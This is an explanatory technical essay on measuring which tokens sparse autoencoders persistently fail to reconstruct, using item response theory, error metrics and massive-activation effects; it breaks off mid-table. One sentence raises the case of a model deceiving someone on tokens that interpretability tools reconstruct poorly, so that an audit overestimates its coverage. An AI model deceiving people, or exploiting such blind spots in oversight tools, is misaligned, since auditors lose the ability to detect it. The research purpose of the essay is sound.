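# Measuring which inputs are persistently hard for interpretability tools with item response theory

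## Sparse autoencoders, their errors, and the idea of a hard token

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rewrite a language model's internal state as a sum of a few readable parts. The rewriting leaves some of the internal state unexplained, and much more of it for some pieces of text than for others. Item response theory is a family of statistical models from educational and psychological testing that estimate, from a single table of results, how able each test-taker is and how difficult each question is. Together, they raise the question of whether a piece of text has a difficulty for SAEs in the sense that an exam question has one for pupils.

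### What an autoencoder decomposes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, that every layer updates. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's numbers separately. Both add their output to the residual stream (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*). The value of the residual stream at one token and one layer is called an activation vector, which has 768 entries in GPT-2 small and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B.

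A single neuron in a model tends to respond to many unrelated concepts, so it is hard to interpret on its own. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) breaks into four claims. The first two are that an activation is a combination of independent, interpretable features, and that each feature is a direction in activation space, with the length along that direction giving the feature's strength. The other two are that only a few features are present at any moment, and that there are more features than the activation vector has entries, so their directions must overlap. He and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful framework rather than settled fact, and cite counterexamples to it.

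If the hypothesis is roughly right, a method that finds the directions also finds the concepts. An SAE attempts this with an encoder and a decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, and training sets the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$. The function $\sigma$ turns most entries to zero. What comes out of the encoder, $f(x)$, is a sparse code with one non-negative number for each learned direction, nearly all of them zero. The decoder multiplies each learned direction by its number and adds up the results to give $\hat{x}$, the reconstruction. Training then minimises a loss with two terms:

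$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term is the squared length of the difference between the input and its reconstruction. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises using many directions at once. Without it, the network could copy its input through a dense code that nobody could read. Designs differ mainly in $S$ and $\sigma$. Early SAEs penalised the sum of the entries in the code. The JumpReLU design sets every entry below a learned threshold to zero and penalises the number of entries that remain. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty and kept only the $k$ largest entries, a design known as TopK. The choice matters for what follows because a TopK SAE uses the same number of directions on every token, while a JumpReLU SAE can use more on some tokens than on others.

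Four quantities describe a trained SAE and its failures. Its width is the number of learned directions. Its L0 is the average number of directions that it uses per token. The reconstruction error is the vector $x - \hat{x}$, the original activation minus the reconstruction. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the mean squared error divided by the error that would result from always guessing the average activation:

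$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|_2^2}$$

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than the constant guess. Some papers use a different denominator. He et al., for example, report an "explained variance" that divides the squared error by the squared length of $x$. When the average activation is far from zero, this denominator is larger than the FVU's and the SAE looks better, so figures from different papers may not be comparable even when they have similar names.

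### Several widths at the same layer

Training SAEs for a modern model takes a lot of computing power, so most researchers use sets that a few groups have released. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 models, or over 2,000 counting every sparsity setting. This took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. The SAEs range in width from about 16,000 to about a million directions.

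At a given sparsity, a wider SAE reconstructs better, so for most purposes one would use the widest available. But a direction in a narrow SAE often seems to split into several specialised directions in a wider one, so the added width does not all go to new concepts. To let others study this feature splitting, Lieberum and colleagues also released narrower SAEs. They trained six SAEs on the same data at the same site, doubling the width at each step from $2^{14}$ to $2^{19}$ and holding the sparsity penalty fixed. They trained one such set at layer 12 of the 2-billion-parameter model and another at layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter one.

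Llama Scope covers every layer of Llama-3.1-8B at four sites, but with only two SAE widths, 32K and 128K, at each. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) covers the five Gemma 3 models, up to 27 billion parameters. At four chosen layers of each model, it provides residual-stream SAEs in four widths, from 16K to 1M, at target L0s of 10, 50 and 150. For one combination of width and L0, it also includes copies that differ only in the random seed. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes the training loss for these SAEs as a Matryoshka loss, which optimises several nested widths together in one training run. The small inner sets of features tend to represent coarse, widely reused concepts, while the outer ones represent specific concepts.

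Reconstruction is only one measure of an SAE's quality. *SAEBench* (2025) tested the Gemma Scope SAEs and found that three measures of the quality of the learned directions got worse at larger widths. In the extreme case, Gao and colleagues note, an infinitely wide SAE that uses a single direction per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by keeping a separate direction for every possible activation, but it would explain nothing. Ranking SAEs by error therefore shows only how accurately they reconstruct activations, and a token that every SAE reconstructs well may still have a useless explanation.

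Transcoders, which Dunefsky and colleagues study, also leave an error. A transcoder approximates what an MLP sublayer does to its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs an activation. Its loss includes $\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2$, the squared difference between the true output and the approximation, which does not reach zero. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* replaces the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a version that spans layers, so that researchers can trace a computation step by step. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains that researchers add the error back for a particular prompt, which restores the original MLP outputs exactly. The error then appears in the diagram as an unlabeled node. According to *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a LessWrong post, these nodes often carry a non-trivial share of the causal influence, especially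 on complex, rare or unusual prompts.

### An error that levels off

If the remainder shrank steadily towards nothing as SAEs grew, it would be a matter of budget. The best-known evidence that it does not comes from Gao and colleagues, who trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-2 small and on a family of models that share GPT-4's design, the largest of them with 16 million directions. Error fell with width along a power law, the pattern in which each doubling of width removes the same fraction of the error. But a pure power law fitted the measurements substantially worse than a power law plus a constant. For the GPT-4 SAEs, with $n$ as the width and $k$ as the number of active directions, they obtained:

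$$L(n,k) = e^{\,-0.50 + 0.26 \ln k - 0.017 \ln n - 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{\,-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k}$$

Here $L$ is the normalised squared error, which is the FVU under another name. Only the first term depends on width.

With $k=32$ active directions, the formula gives an error of about 0.42 for an SAE with 131,000 directions and about 0.30 for one with 16.8 million. About 0.20 of each is a constant that greater width cannot remove. The 128-fold increase in width therefore removes a little over half of the error that width can remove, and the constant makes up two thirds of what remains. Raising $k$ to 128 helps somewhat, lowering the constant to about 0.18. The formula holds only while $k$ is small, because reconstruction becomes trivial once $k$ approaches the number of entries in the vector.

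Gao and colleagues had not expected the constant. A language model's loss has a floor because text is partly unpredictable, but an arbitrarily large autoencoder can in principle reconstruct its input perfectly. They tentatively suggest that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, down to something like pure noise. To test how noise behaves, they trained SAEs on random Gaussian vectors with 768 entries. Error fell with width to the power −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for GPT-2 small activations of similar size. At the shallower rate, a thousandfold increase in width would remove only about a quarter of the error. The error from such a component would look constant over any practical range of widths, whether or not it would vanish at infinite width. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) starts from the finding of a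 constant, which implies that simply scaling SAEs might never capture some parts of a model's hidden state.

The scaling law describes an average over tokens, so it does not show how the constant term is distributed across them. A floor of 0.20 could arise because every token keeps a fifth of its variance unexplained, or because SAEs eventually reconstruct four tokens in five almost perfectly and the fifth not at all. In the first case no token is especially hard, but in the second some tokens never become easy, and it would be useful to know which.

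Errors are uneven at any one width. Lieberum and colleagues found that reconstruction loss is close to zero on the first few tokens of a sequence and rises quickly after them. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that error is lower for activations that come from more common short word sequences. SAE designers already describe some tokens as difficult to reconstruct, and *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proposes using more directions for them. These findings don't establish that a token that is hard for one SAE is also hard for others. A narrow SAE may reconstruct a rare phrase poorly only because it has no direction available for it, and a wider SAE may reconstruct the same phrase well. Testing whether a token is persistently hard requires comparing its scores across many SAEs, so the scores have to be kept separate instead of averaged.

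### Tokens as items, autoencoders as respondents

In educational testing terms, each token in its context, at one site in the model, is an item, and each SAE is a respondent. Running every SAE on every token and recording how well it did produces a response matrix with one row per respondent and one column per item. The small matrix below uses invented figures, with the share of variance recovered as the score.

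| Respondent | Token A | Token B | Token C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, width 16K | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| SAE, width 131K | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| SAE, width 1M | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.77 |

The last column is what a scaling law summarises, and it shows steady progress. The other columns show that token B was hard for the narrow SAE but is easy for the wide one, while token C is still almost as hard as before. The two looked similar at width 16K, so a list of the worst tokens for that SAE alone would have grouped them together.

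Item response theory uses such a table to estimate an ability for each respondent and a difficulty for each item, both on a single scale that nobody observes directly. Able respondents tend to do well on most items, but only the more able are likely to score well on difficult ones. Items also differ in discrimination, which is how sharply the score improves as ability rises. Strong and weak respondents do about equally well on an item with a discrimination near zero, so it provides almost no information about ability. Some versions add a ceiling, the best score that any respondent can reach on the item. Token C might then have a very high difficulty, in which case some far larger SAE would succeed on it, or a low ceiling, in which case none would.

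Researchers have already applied item response theory to AI systems, treating the systems as respondents. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) used simulations to compare it with simple averaging as a way to rank ten systems on ten items when some results were missing and difficulty affected which ones. In the worst case, with 70 percent of the results missing, the ranking by averages correlated with the true ranking at only 0.24, while the correlation for item response theory was at least 0.993 throughout the simulations. That advantage does not carry over to SAEs, because anyone who has the activations can run every SAE on every token, so no results have to be missing. The case for using item response theory here therefore depends on whether it describes tokens better than their average error does.

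The analogy's usefulness depends on three questions: whether a token's difficulty is stable, so that different groups of SAEs would rank the tokens similarly; which properties predict it, such as frequency, position or activation size; and whether safety-relevant behaviour is over-represented among the hard tokens. Lieberum and colleagues list preventing deception or manipulation by AI agents among the hopes for this kind of research. If the tokens on which a model deceives someone were also the ones that SAEs reconstruct worst, an auditor who relied on a good average FVU would overestimate how well the SAEs work on the tokens that matter most to the audit.

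No published study appears to have fitted an item response model to the per-token errors of SAEs. The paper with the closest title, *Autoencoded sparse Bayesian in-IRT factorization, calibration, and amortized inference* (2022), uses an autoencoder to fit an item response model to a questionnaire about work disability. Researchers have gathered evidence on parts of the problem for other purposes. For example, Engels and colleagues found that larger SAEs mostly fail on the same contexts as smaller ones. In 2024, Lieberum and colleagues asked the broader question of how much SAEs miss and how much that matters in practice, and McDougall and colleagues repeated it almost word for word a year later. By then, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, their team at Google DeepMind had given fundamental research on tools like SAEs a lower priority.

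## Choosing what counts as a reconstruction failure

A response matrix contains one score for each SAE on each token, and that score can sensibly be computed in more than one way. The choice of method can change which tokens count as hard, sometimes completely, mainly because in many language models a few tokens have activations many times longer than the rest, and each method treats those tokens differently.

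### Five scores for one token

With $x$ and $\hat{x}$ as before, write $e = x - \hat{x}$ for the reconstruction error at one token. The simplest score is the squared error, $\|e\|^2$, whose average over tokens is the numerator of the FVU. Two other scores adjust for the length of the activation:

$$E_{\text{rel}} = \frac{\|e\|^2}{\|x\|^2}, \qquad \cos(x,\hat{x}) = \frac{x \cdot \hat{x}}{\|x\|\,\|\hat{x}\|}$$

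Relative error divides the squared error by the activation's squared length. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of the activation and its reconstruction, so a reconstruction that has exactly the right direction but is ten times too long still gets a perfect score of 1.

A fourth score leaves one direction out. Let $v_1$ be the unit vector along which a model's activations vary most, which statisticians call the first principal component, or PC1. The matrix $P_\perp = I - v_1 v_1^\top$ removes whatever part of a vector lies along $v_1$. The error outside the dominant direction is then

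$$E_\perp = \frac{\|P_\perp e\|^2}{\|P_\perp (x - \bar{x})\|^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation.

Splice loss works differently, because it depends on the rest of the model. One replaces $x$ with $\hat{x}$, lets the remaining layers run, and compares the model's predictions before and after. If $p_x$ and $p_{\hat{x}}$ are the two sets of next-token probabilities and $y$ is the token that actually comes next, there are two common versions:

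$$\Delta_{\text{CE}} = \log p_x(y) - \log p_{\hat{x}}(y), \qquad D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_v p_x(v) \log \frac{p_x(v)}{p_{\hat{x}}(v)}$$

The first measure is the increase in cross-entropy, the loss that language models are trained to minimise. On a single token, this increase can be negative if the reconstruction raises the probability of the correct token, and it can be zero even when the probabilities of all the other tokens have changed. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole predicted distributions and is zero only when they are identical, so it is the safer choice for scoring individual tokens.

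The scores can disagree even in a small invented example. Suppose activations have only two entries, the first lies along the dominant direction, and the average activation is zero. Token A has activation (100, 10) and reconstruction (100, 2). Token B has activation (3, 10) and reconstruction (3, 6).

| Score | Token A | Token B | Harder token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 64 | 16 | A |
| Relative error | 0.006 | 0.147 | B |
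| Cosine similarity | 0.997 | 0.985 | B |
| Error outside the dominant direction | 0.64 | 0.16 | A |

The SAE gets the first entry exactly right on both tokens. It loses most of token A's second entry, but A's first entry is so large that the loss barely affects relative error or cosine similarity. Squared error agrees here with the error outside the dominant direction, but it wouldn't if the reconstruction of A were (91, 10). The squared error would then rise to 81, while the error outside the dominant direction would fall to zero.

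### Massive activations

Real models have tokens like A. At a few positions, often at the start of a sequence, a few entries of the activation vector are very large. Researchers call these values massive activations and connect them with attention sinks, which are tokens that, whatever their meaning, receive a lot of attention from later tokens. Goodfire's *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?* reports that the average length of activations at the start of a sequence is 13.7 times the ordinary length in Gemma-2-2B and 54.8 times in Qwen2.5-3B.

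Such tokens can dominate an average. The FVU in effect weights each token by its squared distance from the average activation. If one token in a hundred has an activation 50 times as long as the others, and all the long activations point the same way, those tokens get roughly 95 percent of the weight.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect in ten language models. In the middle layers, between 70 and 99.9 percent of the variance lay along PC1. To find out how much this flattered the SAEs, they split the FVU in two. The part of an error along PC1 and the part outside it are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras their squared lengths add:

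$$\|e\|^2 = \|v_1 v_1^\top e\|^2 + \|P_\perp e\|^2$$

The same holds for $x - \bar{x}$. Let $w_1$ be the share of the variance that lies along PC1. Averaging over tokens and dividing by the total variance gives

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

where the content FVU is the unexplained fraction of the variance outside PC1. The SAEs reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly, so that less than 0.3 percent of the total error lay along it. Dropping that term leaves

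$$\frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}}{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w_1}$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, $w_1$ is 0.99888, which gives a factor of about 893, close to the measured ratio of 891. The SAEs for that model explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but only 67 percent of the variance outside PC1.

| Model | Variance along PC1 | Total FVU | Content FVU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
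| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 891 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 31.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 30.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 3.3 |

The Qwen SAEs are 180 times as accurate as the Gemma-2-9B SAEs by total FVU, but less accurate outside PC1.

These figures are averages, and whether the massive tokens are themselves hard depends on the model. In GPT-2, the 1.4 percent of tokens with the longest activations had less than half the squared error outside PC1 that ordinary tokens had. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the longest 1.9 percent had 18 times as much as ordinary tokens. Much of the Qwen excess came from how the SAEs used their limited number of directions. On massive tokens, about 63 of the 64 active directions were at least partly aligned with PC1, which left little capacity for anything else. When Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on activations with the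 PC1 part removed, and added it back to the output afterwards, the error on Qwen's massive tokens fell by 88 percent. Most of the difficulty of these tokens therefore came from how the SAEs were trained, and the tokens would have ranked as much easier under a different training method.

Excluding tokens by activation norm is more reliable than excluding them by position. Dropping the first token of every sequence lowers the share of variance along PC1 from 97 to 4 percent in GPT-2 and from 97 to 3 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen-2.5-7B, however, the share stays at 99.7 percent because massive activations also occur later in the text.

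The ratio of content FVU to total FVU varies among the released SAEs that a study would probably use. It is 1.25 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, one of the layers where Gemma Scope offers SAEs in six widths, and 1.56 at layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B. Within each of these layers, the ratio was the same for every width and sparsity that Delisle and Tan checked. Switching from total to content FVU would therefore not change how these SAEs rank within each layer, but it could change how the tokens rank.

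Qwen Scope, a set of SAEs for Qwen models, is the extreme case. Its developers left activations of extreme length out of the training data. For an SAE at layer 18 of Qwen3-8B with 50 active directions, the total FVU over all tokens looks respectable at 0.23, but the content FVU is 20.8, which means that outside PC1 the SAE's squared error is about twenty times that of always guessing the average. Removing the 0.8 percent of tokens with the longest activations lowers the content FVU to 0.34 but raises the total FVU to 0.33. The total rises because those tokens contribute a lot of error but even more variance, which is the denominator of FVU.

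### Failures on long activations that averages miss

In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) trace a related failure to the encoder. A standard SAE decides which directions to use by taking the inner product of the activation with each row of its encoder matrix, so doubling the activation's length doubles every inner product. Most recent language models, however, use RMSNorm to rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each sublayer uses it. Length still has a small influence, because a longer vector turns less when later layers add their outputs to the stream. In Naihin and Stambler's tests on Qwen3-8B, swapping the directions of two random tokens' activations changed the predictions 87 to 2,560 times as much as swapping their lengths, depending on the layer.

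Naihin and Stambler therefore built an SAE whose encoder uses cosine similarity multiplied by the activation's length raised to a learned power. A power of 1 would give the standard encoder, but training settled on about 0.26. At layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, with 65,536 directions and 500 million training tokens, the new SAE and a standard one both explained 77 percent of the variance overall. They then sorted the tokens into four equal groups by activation length. In the three groups with shorter activations, the two SAEs performed equally well. In the top group, the cosine SAE scored 0.33 for explained variance and the standard SAE scored −184, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the group's average. The standard SAE's reconstructions in that group were 9.5 times as long as the originals. A standard SAE that other researchers had trained scored −136 on the same test.

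Naihin and Stambler attribute the contrast with the good overall figure to how they normalized the errors. They divided each group's error by the variance within that group, which in the top group is small compared with the variance of the whole sample. With four groups of equal size, the top group's variance would have to be less than about half a percent of the overall variance to produce these figures. That would be surprising in the group with the most extreme activations, so the overall and group figures may not cover exactly the same tokens. It is also unclear how much of the top group fails. Delisle and Tan found that only 0.8 percent of tokens at this layer of the same model had activations more than five times the median length, so a small minority could be responsible for the whole group's score. Reporting errors for each token would show how many tokens fail.

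Cosine similarity would miss much of this failure, since a reconstruction 9.5 times as long as the original can still point in the right direction. Even if its direction were perfect, its relative error would be $(9.5 - 1)^2$, or about 72.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, found another hidden failure while testing how far it could cut the memory needed to train SAEs. It compared 72 SAEs of equal width, trained at different numerical precisions on equal amounts of data from Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-3B. Its main benchmark, sparse probing, used 113 tasks to test whether a few of an SAE's directions are enough to classify texts. Storing the optimizer's running averages in 8 bits instead of 32 lowered the Gemma score by 0.0027, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is less than the 0.0056 spread between full-precision runs that differed only in random seed.

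Goodfire had also kept some kinds of token out of the training data, including those at the start of a sequence. On these, the 8-bit SAEs had 23.5 times the error of the full-precision ones for Gemma, and 5.6 times for Qwen. Unfamiliarity alone does not explain the failure, because one of the excluded kinds of token had shorter activations than usual, and its error at every level of precision was between 0.94 and 1.24 times the full-precision error. The benchmark did not reveal the damage because it averages over hundreds of thousands of ordinary tokens.

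Width made the problem worse even at full precision. An SAE's error on the excluded long activations was 2.8 times its error on ordinary tokens with 32,768 directions, and 17.3 times with 131,072. A fourfold increase in width reduces error on ordinary tokens by far less than the sixfold needed to explain this change, so error on the long activations must have risen. If such tokens were items in a response matrix, the SAEs that did better on the other items would do worse on these. An average would hide this pattern, and a model that assumed one general ability would have trouble fitting it. But the SAEs never trained on these tokens, so the result concerns how SAEs generalise and is little evidence of what a wider SAE could learn from them.

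### The same amount of error can do different amounts of damage

All the scores so far measure how far the reconstruction is from the original. An error's effect on the model's predictions also depends on its direction, as Wes Gurnee showed in a 2024 test on GPT-2 small. Gurnee replaced the residual-stream activations for about 2 million tokens, in 16,000 sequences of 128, with SAE reconstructions, one layer at a time. For comparison, Gurnee replaced each activation with a random point at the same distance from the original as the reconstruction. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, as measured by KL divergence. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention layers, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

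Replacing every activation in a sequence at once creates a difficulty for scoring single tokens, because attention carries errors forward and the prediction at one token then reflects the errors at all earlier ones. Gurnee also ran a version that replaced only the activation at position 32. The changes were smaller, but reconstructions still did more than twice the damage of random errors, so accumulated error does not explain the gap. A further check drew 500 random errors for each of several individual tokens. For some tokens the SAE's error was about as harmful as a typical random one, and for others it was far worse. (The size of this gap was correlated across layers, which suggests that some tokens are consistently hard, and Gurnee found no correlation with how common a token is.)

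The results seemed to imply that SAEs make unusually harmful errors. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) argued that the comparison was unfair. Gurnee's random errors were equally likely to point in any direction, while real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If the model is less sensitive to changes in directions where activations vary little, purely random errors are too mild a baseline. They tried two alternatives of the same length. One was the difference between two random vectors drawn with the same covariance as real activations, and the other was the difference between two real activations from unrelated tokens.

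Lee and Heimersheim first repeated Gurnee's comparison and confirmed the gap, but it mostly closed when they used the new baselines. At layer 6, the SAE reconstructions changed the predictions about as much as the realistic random vectors did. The match varied at other layers, and they could not explain why. SAE errors are therefore about as harmful as other realistic changes of the same size, at least on average. Because the new comparison used means over the whole sample, it doesn't show whether the individual tokens on which Gurnee saw unusually harmful errors would still stand out.

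Both experiments suggest that two errors of equal length can have very different effects on the model, which matters for scoring tokens. End-to-end SAEs, for example, are trained on the model's final predictions instead of on the activation alone, and Lee and Heimersheim note that these SAEs generally have a large squared error but a small KL divergence. They would therefore rank near the bottom by squared error and near the top by splice loss. Delisle and Tan's figures show a similar mismatch between models. Inserting the Qwen-2.5-7B reconstructions, which explained 99.96 percent of the variance, raised the model's cross-entropy by 0.115 nats per prediction (a nat is the unit of the natural logarithm). The increase was only 0.080 nats for Gemma-2-9B, even though its SAEs left 180 times as large a share of the total variance unexplained.

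A weakness of splice loss is that it combines how badly the SAE reconstructed a token with how much the model's next prediction depends on that token. In the middle of a fixed phrase, where the next word is almost certain, even a poor reconstruction may not noticeably raise the loss. The token would then look easy even though the SAE had lost most of its content, which might matter several sentences later.

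### Low error does not mean correct features

Even a perfect score on all five measures would not establish that an SAE had found the concepts a model uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial data, where the true features are known. They generated activations with 100 entries by adding up about 20 features at a time from a list of 3,200 random directions, and gave the SAEs the correct width and L0. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the true features, but the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them the most common ones. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. BatchTopK, a variant that limits the total number of active directions across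 a batch of tokens, recovered only 3 of the 3,200, although it explained 67 percent of the variance.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with some parts fixed at, or held close to, random starting values. These constrained SAEs explained 79 percent of the variance, against 85 percent for normal ones, and came close on automated interpretability scores (0.87 against 0.90) and sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72). One constraint requires each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, but in a space of 2,304 dimensions the direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with almost any target, so these SAEs may have learned something real. The comparison is stronger as a criticism of the metrics, which barely distinguish SAEs that had very different opportunities to learn.

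An SAE with the wrong directions can reconstruct better than one with the right ones. Suppose two perpendicular features of equal strength always occur together, and an SAE may use only one direction per token. If its directions are the two true features, it can capture only one of them and loses half of the squared length, whereas a single direction halfway between them loses nothing. The same thing happens in a larger toy model with 50 features, about 11 of them active at a time. At an L0 of 1, a trained SAE reconstructs better than one whose directions are set by hand to the true features, although the trained SAE's directions bear almost no relation to those features. At an L0 of 11, the trained SAE recovers all 50. A token can thus be easy for an SAE with too small an L0 because that SAE has learned to blend the concepts that usually occur together on such tokens.

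Naihin and Stambler's two SAEs show the same thing on a real model. They explained equal shares of the variance, but the best single direction classified texts correctly 67 percent of the time in the standard SAE and 81 percent of the time in the version that learns a separate power for each direction.

### Matching the score to the question

Squared error is the right score for finding where an SAE's total error comes from, because it is the only one of the five that adds up across tokens to the figure SAE developers report. It measures difficulty poorly when activation lengths vary, since a long activation can have a large squared error even when the reconstruction is excellent. Relative error corrects for length and works well among ordinary tokens, but on tokens with massive activations it mostly measures whether the SAE has reproduced a single direction. Cosine similarity suits sites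 where the model discards length before using the activation, but it needs to be paired with the ratio $\|\hat{x}\|/\|x\|$ to catch reconstructions that are far too long.

The error outside the dominant direction is the strongest candidate for estimating how hard a token's content is to reconstruct. It should be computed with the same $v_1$ for every SAE, and massive tokens should be grouped separately so that their training problems are not mistaken for difficult content. Splice loss is better suited to an auditor who wants to know whether the model would have behaved differently if it had received only what the SAE captured. For that purpose, KL divergence is preferable to cross-entropy, and tokens should be replaced one at a time, although this requires a separate model run for each pair of token and SAE.

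The other four scores need only $x$, $\hat{x}$ and the mean and dominant direction of the activations, so a study can compute them all in a single pass. Comparing them is a quick first test of any list of hard tokens. If a token is among the worst by relative error but has an ordinary error once the dominant direction is removed, or the reverse, its position on the list depends on the choice of score. It would then be premature to call the token persistently hard, no matter how many SAEs give the same result.

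## Item response models for reconstruction scores

The first item response models were for exam answers that are right or wrong, and their parameters are easiest to understand in that setting. Reconstruction scores are continuous, so using the original models on them requires choosing a pass mark, such as a relative error below 0.25, and recording which SAEs pass on which tokens.

### The Rasch model

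Let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if SAE $i$ passes on token $j$ and 0 if it fails. The simplest item response model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, gives each SAE an ability $\theta_i$ and each token a difficulty $b_j$:

$$P(Y_{ij}=1) = \sigma(\theta_i - b_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. (It is unrelated to the $\sigma$ in an SAE's encoder.) An SAE whose ability equals a token's difficulty passes with probability 0.5. The probability rises to 0.73 if ability is one unit above difficulty, and to 0.88 if it is two units above. The plot of pass probability against ability is the same S-shaped curve for every token, shifted further right for harder tokens. Only the difference between ability and difficulty matters, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary, and it is often set at the average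 ability.

The formula implies that the ratio of two SAEs' odds of passing is the same on every token, which is a strong assumption. The odds of passing, $P/(1-P)$, equal $e^{\theta_i - b_j}$, so dividing the odds for SAE $i$ by the odds for SAE $k$ on the same token cancels the token's difficulty $b_j$ and leaves $e^{\theta_i - \theta_k}$. If a wide SAE has three times the odds of a narrow one on a comma, it must also have three times the odds on a rare surname.

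Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a chapter of an online textbook on measuring AI systems, proves that among models that depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty, the Rasch model is the only one in which a respondent's total number of passes contains all the information in the data about its ability. Likewise, in a complete table, two tokens on which the same number of SAEs pass get the same estimated difficulty, whichever SAEs those are, so Rasch difficulty ranks tokens exactly as a count of passes does. The model's advantage over the count is that it makes testable predictions, such as the constant odds ratio.

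The meaning of the probability is less obvious when the respondent is an SAE. As Stanford AIMS Lab points out, researchers can ask a language model the same question many times and count how often its sampled answers are correct. An SAE produces the same reconstruction every time, so the probability has to describe either variation among SAEs of similar ability, such as copies trained from different random seeds, or the parts of the result that ability and difficulty leave unexplained. The item response model also assumes that these unexplained parts are independent from one token to the next, which is doubtful for neighbouring tokens in the same passage.

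### Discrimination and the ceiling

The two-parameter model adds a discrimination $a_j$ for each token:

$$P(Y_{ij}=1) = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big)$$

A large $a_j$ makes the curve steep, and an $a_j$ close to zero makes it nearly flat.

Curves with different slopes can cross, so which of two items is harder can depend on the respondent's ability. *TaskEval* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2024), which estimated how difficult programming tasks are for five language models, illustrates this with two hypothetical tasks of difficulty 0.5 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Models with an ability above 0.6 do better on the second task, despite its higher difficulty, because its curve is steeper. Discrimination can also be negative, meaning that abler respondents do worse. Tambon and colleagues list noise, mistakes in the answer key and examples that a weaker model has memorised among the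 possible reasons. For SAEs, the long activations that Goodfire left out of training would probably have negative discrimination.

Another version of the model puts a ceiling $d_j$ on the probability of success:

$$P(Y_{ij}=1) = \frac{d_j}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues applied this model to a reading comprehension leaderboard in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative* and called the ceiling "feasibility". One of their examples is a question about who the first president was that doesn't name a country. Even an excellent system will often get it wrong because it doesn't know which country is meant. For a token, one possible cause of a low ceiling is the part of the error that no linear function of the activation can predict.

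Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, also include a lower limit $c_j$:

$$P(Y_{ij}=1) = c_j + (d_j - c_j)\,\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i-b_j)\big)$$

In an exam, $c_j$ is the chance of guessing correctly. A continuous score can also have a lower limit, even though an SAE doesn't guess. For example, on a token with a massive activation, even a poor SAE recovers most of the squared length by reproducing the dominant direction. Each extra parameter needs data to estimate it. Zhou and colleagues fitted four parameters per question to the right-or-wrong answers of only 12 language models.

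### Three invented tokens

The following relative errors are invented. They show how four SAEs of rising width might reconstruct three tokens.

| Token | SAE 1 | SAE 2 | SAE 3 | SAE 4 | Passes below 0.25 | Passes below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.385 | 0.38 | 0 | 4 |

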